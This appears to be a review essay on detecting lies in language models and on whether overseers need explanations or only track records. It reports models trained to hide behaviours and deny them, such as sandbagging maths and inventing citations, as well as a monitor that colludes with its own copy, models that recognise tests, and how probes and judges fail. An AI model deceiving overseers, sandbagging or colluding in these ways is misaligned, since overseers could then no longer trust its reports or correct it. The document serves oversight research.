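Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes distinguished the characters' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones, but the prompts also differed, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, the Apollo-style probe's score on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse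 than guessing.

Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say in its usual role as an assistant. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat. One could defend the probes here by arguing that role-play isn't lying and that a probe therefore doesn't need to detect it.

That defence doesn't work for another of their tests. A model gets the question "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The answer (13) is correct but in the wrong brackets, while [11] is wrong but follows the instruction. Seven of the eight probes usually rated answers like [11] as more honest than ones like (13). The eighth did not, but on other tests it often rated lies as the honest answers. In the data used to build such probes, honest answers tend to follow instructions, and the probes had apparently learned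 to detect obedience.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included true answers that break an instruction. It scored 0.976 on the character test and 1.000 on the bracket test. The bracket result was expected, because they had built the training data to remove that fault, but the improvement on the character test is encouraging. The researchers expect other misleading associations to remain. On another model, one of the older probes passed all the tests for known confusions but scored only 0.171 on the character test.

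A disagreement between a probe and a model's answer doesn't prove that the model lied, even when the probe tracks truth. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes were often more accurate than models' answers simply because the probes handled uncertain questions better. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* argues that, even if language models have beliefs, the early probing methods were unlikely to measure them.

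### Consistency across situations

A third source of evidence is whether a model's behaviour is consistent. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally to record what the model apparently believed, then asked it again under pressure and looked for contradictions. An advantage of this method is that anyone who can talk to the model can use it.

But models contradict themselves for many reasons. When a user voices an opinion, a model may change its answer to please them, or because it was never sure and would have changed it anyway. Hopkins and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, review the apparent lies with all the available information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

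A contradiction between what a model does and what it claims to know is more convincing evidence. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its users were women and to deny knowing their gender. The model used the feminine form *allée* when a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when a user asked directly about their gender, it replied that it had no information. It could not have chosen that verb form consistently without some assumption about the user.

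### Four detectors and two kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues compared these sources of evidence in the most thorough test so far, using the four detectors described in the table. Three use activations or how strongly a model leans towards certain answers. For the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reads the chain of thought and the answer, then judges whether the model lied. The method that asks unrelated questions comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), and works only if a lie affects what the model says next.

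The first test used 31 openly available models, prompted to lie about trivia. It included only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that the model knew the answer. Sixty-four prompts gave various motives for lying, including pressure, role-play and plain instruction, and another 64 encouraged honesty. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging because people worry most about those models.

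For the second test, they trained 13 models, each to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. Besides the models with beliefs about gender, some deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, some invented academic citations, and some subtly promoted themselves over rival models. The researchers asked each model about its own hidden behaviour, where they expected lies, and about behaviours it didn't have, where they expected honest answers.

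The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations while the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How far the model leans towards yes or no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
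| Judge | The chain of thought and the answer | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two models used for training | 0.82 |

Two of the detectors did no better, or hardly better, than chance on trained lies, partly because of where the threshold was set. The Apollo-style probe still ranked a trained lie as more suspicious than an honest answer about 75% of the time, but its threshold had been chosen on ordinary chats and was in the wrong place.

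To test whether extra training had caused the detection failures, Cooney and colleagues told a model without that training to behave like the ones that hid their belief about gender. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions failed on this model too, so they seem to miss this kind of lie however it is produced. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the extra training caused its later decline.

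The judge's score of 0.82 overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues had trained the models to think about their secrets in the chain of thought and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The remaining lies were ones that a reader of the chain of thought could find. The judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models in the first test, none of which reasons in writing before it answers.

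### Two hopes and a circle

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many in an audit. It could then respond to general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically, and its mistakes would matter less because auditors would check its alarms by other means. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a particular dangerous goal.

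Someone deciding whether to release a powerful model would want the strong hope to be fulfilled. A single dangerous action may be a mistake that will not recur, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. But a model could have bad goals without being aware of them, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not catch it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

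The strong hope also faces a circularity problem. To test a detector on the model that calls the sky green, researchers must first show that the model believes the sky is blue, and any method of showing this is already a kind of lie detector. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some existing method can expose in at least one setting, which may exclude the lies they fear most.

Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce the circularity by looking for the beliefs in tasks unlike those in the training, such as the French translation. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks for one version of Qwen and 78% for the next. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. Rates below 100% are to be expected, because a model can often complete these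 tasks without using the belief.

This is better evidence than most earlier studies had. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and in most of them found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For AuditBench, one of the seven, the developers checked that the models showed the hidden behaviours. That was enough for testing auditors, but testing lie detectors also requires evidence of what the models believe.

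### True statements that mislead

Mr Bronston would have passed a test that detected only false statements, and Berger asked whether language models could do the same. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. Berger gave a small Gemma model and a small Llama model two worked examples and told them to deceive without lying. The Gemma model chose the misleading answer to 74 of the 97 questions, and the Llama model to 67.

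He then trained truth probes to separate true statements from false ones and applied them to all three types of answer. He trained some probes on isolated statements and others on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue.

| Model | Probe learned from | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
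| Llama | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on isolated statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Training on dialogue narrowed the gap in detection between false and misleading answers, which remained statistically significant only for Gemma. Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may have detected some aspect of deceptiveness as well as falsity. They may also have responded to answers that don't fit the question, such as a remark about predators in reply to a question about hippos.

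A prompt told the models to choose from ready-made answers, so this doesn't show that they would mislead anyone unprompted. It does cast doubt on Smith and colleagues' hope that a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. Their suggestion of asking follow-up questions would help, though. If the examiner had asked whether Mr Bronston himself had held an account, Bronston would have had to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. Berger proposes a more ambitious method: look for what a model represents its listener as believing, and compare that with what it represents as true.

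### Whether the evidence favours looking inside

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that detectors should use a model's internals. The team reasons that a model can deny something by reflex, but it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it to keep its story consistent across many situations. A detector could then find those representations.

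The alternative to a linear probe is a second model that reads the first one's outputs, but FAR.AI sees three weaknesses in this approach. A monitor that is capable enough may not be trustworthy. To illustrate this, FAR.AI built a model that judged dangerous responses accurately except when they came from a copy of itself. A weaker monitor may be easy to fool, as when a small Llama model accepted a program that merely contained the expected test result. And some secrets may leave no trace in the outputs. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it monitors. FAR.AI acknowledges that probes can lose information or track the wrong representation, and that they may generalise less well than monitors with broad knowledge of the world.

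Monitors that read outputs did better in the July 2026 contest than this argument would suggest. EleutherAI's best detector without access to internals scored an average AUROC of 0.926, and its best with access scored 0.945. Even the detector with access relied mostly on a judge that read the conversation. Every probe that EleutherAI checked afterwards did well on some kinds of lie and worse than chance on others.

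The contest may have been easy for such judges, because most of the lies were about facts they could check. EleutherAI found that a judge can even use its own knowledge as a guide to what another model knows. The group took 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie in half the cases, but its wording gave no clue as to which. Three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because Gemma tended to know the answers to the questions they could answer.

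That method fails when the secret concerns the model itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. FAR.AI built a model with such a secret. It uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics, and convincingly denies having this aim unless the questioner gives a password. The password lets researchers confirm that the model can report the aim it otherwise denies, a check they would not have for a model that hid a goal on its own.

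## Whether oversight can do without explanation

Some philosophers think that overseers of AI don't need explanations and should check how often a system is right instead. The small effects of explained advice make this view more attractive. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters in a high-stakes decision is a good outcome.
2. A tested track record can establish that a system produces good outcomes, even if nobody can explain them.
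3. Medicine already works this way, because doctors use drugs whose mechanism is unknown.
4. Overseers should therefore require accuracy, not explanation.

The ethicist Alex London compares opaque AI systems to drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026), London concludes that choosing a more explainable but less accurate system can harm patients, for instance by leaving diseases undiagnosed.

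Buijsman compares this reasoning to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and releases the innocent often enough. He also notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the choice London describes may not always arise.

### What makes a system reliable

The most developed version of the argument is computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They hold that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

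They also argue that explanations only move the problem, because someone has to trust the program that explains dose-AI, and that program may be just as opaque. This is a fair warning about unfaithful explanations, but it overstates the problem. An engineer can test an explanation without trusting the program that produced it, by changing the input the explanation names and running dose-AI again.

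Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can say they are putting safety first. To choose, doctors and parents need to discuss the risks, and an explanation of the algorithm might add little to that discussion.

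Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adds that a system's reliability depends on whether it fits established scientific knowledge and whether experts accept it after testing and debate, as well as on its track record. His example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, and the network achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and nobody is justified in inferring it from facial traits.

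Durán's objection to this network is surely right, but only someone who knows that the network classifies people by their faces can raise it. An overseer who saw only its verdicts and error rate would have no reason to object. His theory therefore does require some explanation of what the system takes into account in general, though not of each output.

Overseers also need a way to find out whether a system is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliabilism can guide action only if the people who assess reliability have a justification available to them, and that institutions typically have to divide up this work. A nurse can't validate dose-AI, but a hospital could employ specialists to test it and tell the nurse when to rely on it.

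### The limits of a track record

A system can do well in one place and badly in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments in the United States with apparent success, although Durán notes reports that IBM had exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the American results could not show whether they were.

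Using a system can also change the conditions that made it accurate. In one case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

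A sceptic can reply that the network's record only supported predictions about patients who received the usual care, so the hospital should have run a trial before using it for anything else. That is good advice, but someone has to realise that the new use needs a trial, and seeing how asthma affected the network's predictions would make the danger obvious.

A record also covers a class of cases rather than the one in front of the overseer. If a scan reader is right 95% of the time, a radiologist can expect five errors in 100 scans but doesn't know which five. A more detailed record might show that the system is right on 99% of scans from five-sixths of patients, but on only 75% from the remaining sixth, who have had surgery. The radiologist would then know to check the second group more carefully. But smaller groups contain fewer tested cases, and an unusual patient may not fit any of them.

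Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

3/n

A system that has passed 1,000 tests could still fail in 0.3% of cases. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail 30 times a day. To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, testers would need about three million passes.

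This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a language model may detect that it is being tested. If Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer only because it recognised a test, a thousand more scenarios of the same kind would mainly show how it behaves in tests. Monitoring it in real use would produce a better record, but would reveal any harm only after it had happened.

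### What an average cannot give the person affected

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that its formula is accurate for 90% of borrowers. That accuracy may be a good reason for the lender to use the formula, but the applicant can't learn from it whether the lender had her income right or counted her postcode against her.

She can also reject the premise that only outcomes matter. Buijsman quotes Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that a just procedure must let defendants be heard even when this isn't necessary to reach the right result. A court that convicted people using a highly accurate formula, without telling them the evidence, would still wrong them. The few innocent people it convicted would have no way to point out the mistake.

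### Whether acceptable reasons make AI redundant

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) agrees that some decisions require explanations but thinks making AI explain them is self-defeating. Suppose a system refuses someone a loan and gives their height as a reason. A loan officer can reject this reason only if she knows which considerations are acceptable. But if she knows that, a programmer could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and the lender wouldn't need machine learning.

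This argument conflates several kinds of knowledge. People can recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. A radiologist, for example, can see that the type of scanner is a poor basis for diagnosing a fracture. Knowing which considerations are acceptable is also different from knowing how to weigh them. A lender may be sure that income and debt matter, but need data on thousands of past loans to estimate how much extra income makes up for another 1,000 euros of debt. A doctor may also accept an irregular border as a reason to suspect that a mole is cancerous without being able to define "irregular" in terms of pixels.

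Robbins is more persuasive when he argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. His daughter owes an explanation for hitting her brother, but not for suddenly starting to dance. He would restrict opaque AI to decisions that don't need explaining. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

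Robbins thinks this software can't cause harm, because without it the operator would have missed the same cases. In a footnote, however, he mentions the worry that operators might stop suspecting a cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. If that happened, a more accurate detector could still cause deaths. Finding out whether it happens requires testing operators and software together, and an explanation of each alert would not replace that test.

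He also discusses software that detects cancerous moles better than dermatologists but performs poorly on dark skin. Testers can discover this without any explanation of how the software works, provided they think to compare its results for different skin colours.

### Whether people meet the same standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) support their charge of a double standard by quoting a researcher who says human credit checkers rely heavily on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds. Such a checker may later give a respectable reason for the decision and sincerely believe it.

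In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be used unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such demands could keep useful systems out of the areas that would gain most from them. They still support a right to explanation, but want explanations of the kind people give each other. For example, someone who asks why Mary is staying at home on Saturday wants to hear that she is saving for a house, not how her neurons produced the decision.

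Their argument is therefore about which explanations to require, not whether to require any. It works well against giving every borrower an account of a network's internal parts, but less well against giving one to auditors, because they sometimes have to look beyond the reasons a system gives.

Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is less dangerous, because the hidden processes behind people's decisions are much the same in everyone and we have long experience of them. AI systems learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. A passenger might expect a tired driver to miss a real traffic light, but would hardly expect this mistake.

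Hill's argument shows why we should be more cautious with machines, but that caution could mean more testing instead of more explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, but limit it to two kinds of situation.

### When a more accurate system leads to worse decisions

In his main reply to the sceptics, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on how that person uses the system.

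In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system was right 86% of the time. People were right 55.5% of the time without its help and 53.9% with it, mostly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters evaluated job applications. Those with a system that was right 85% of the time did worse than those with one that was right 75% of the time. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted the better system too much.

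These results undermine the inference that an accurate system leads to good decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman accepts that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have done little to improve decisions, but replies that people who saw them were also no better at predicting the system's behaviour, so the explanations had probably failed to give them any real understanding. This is plausible, but it means his argument relies partly on better explanations than most people get today.

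His most direct evidence is a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, in which a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles. People who saw only its answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations. When the chatbot started making more mistakes, the people who saw only answers kept relying on it just as much, and their performance suffered.

Buijsman also argues that explanations help organisations correct mistakes over time. If an applicant accepts all the facts but disputes the lender's reasoning, she needs to know what it was. Developers can also make more precise repairs if they know why a system failed. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers often have no better remedy than retraining the system on different data.

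Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better outcomes despite all these problems, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman concludes that people need to be able to explain the final decision, which doesn't always require explaining the AI. He gives three examples:

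- One system suggests which tests would help to establish whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand.
- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly. An employee evaluates the others without AI help and can explain any rejection.

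In all three, nobody has to approve or reject the AI's answer to the question they are deciding, so overreliance is less of a problem. This seems better than attaching an explanation to a recommendation and hoping people read it.

Some opaque decisions remain, though. If the insurer's software keeps sending claims from one district to an employee, people there will wait longer for their money. The employee can explain why she rejected a claim, but not why the software didn't pay it immediately.

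### Possible substitutes for explanation

One alternative to explanation is to show overseers how likely each answer is to be right. If these probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the answers the system gives with 90% confidence are correct, overseers could concentrate on the uncertain cases. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, probabilities seemed to help more than explanations on visual puzzles, but they could not replace explanations on law-school questions.

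Overall calibration can also hide overconfidence for one group. Suppose a mole detector gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. It is right for 828 of 900 patients with light skin (92%) and 72 of 100 patients with dark skin (72%). Overall, 90% of its answers are correct, so its confidence is calibrated, but that confidence is too high for patients with dark skin. Reporting accuracy for each group would solve this particular problem without explaining any diagnosis.

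Overseers can also use disagreement between models as a warning that a case needs examining, but it is weak grounds for reversing a decision. Agreement can be falsely reassuring, as it was for the people judging used-car prices.

Logs record what a system did. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, an overseer can check the log without asking the agent for its reasons. If the log includes the input and the model version, an investigator can also rerun a disputed case with one fact changed, but this uses the log to help produce a causal explanation rather than replace one. A log of every step can be too long for anyone to read, so someone has to decide what to look for.

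People can find out from test documentation what a system is for, how accurate it is, whom it treats worse, and how well human oversight of it works. Buijsman thinks this is enough for people to object to the use of a system as a whole, but not to challenge the reasoning behind one decision. The refused applicant could learn that the lender uses flagged postcodes, but not whether hers was one of them.

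### How far the sceptic is right about each task

Error correction can largely do without explanation. A radiologist deciding whether to accept a system's diagnosis needs the scan, the system's record on similar patients, and preferably some way to check the answer. She rarely needs to know how the system reached the diagnosis. But the record alone is not enough, because it doesn't show which diagnoses are wrong, and people who trust a good record may stop looking for errors.

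The argument is weakest for contestation. A good record can justify a lender's use of a formula, but a borrower who disputes a refusal needs to know what counted against her. If an employee has genuinely reconsidered the application, the employee's reasons can be enough to explain the new decision, without an explanation from an AI system.

Auditors can do much of their work without explanations. They can measure differences between groups by comparing outputs, and in AuditBench, the most successful tools didn't look inside the models. But auditors also have to decide what to test and predict whether a fault will appear elsewhere. An explanation can help with this, as it did when researchers traced Opus 4.6's answers in Russian to faulty training data.

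The view that oversight can do without explanation is hardest to defend when an overseer suspects deception, because a model that recognises tests can build a good record without being safe. Current lie detectors and descriptions of activations are also too unreliable to establish whether the model is deceptive. A developer who can trust neither the record nor the explanation has a reason to limit what the model can do, for instance by denying it access to systems where a single hidden failure would be disastrous.
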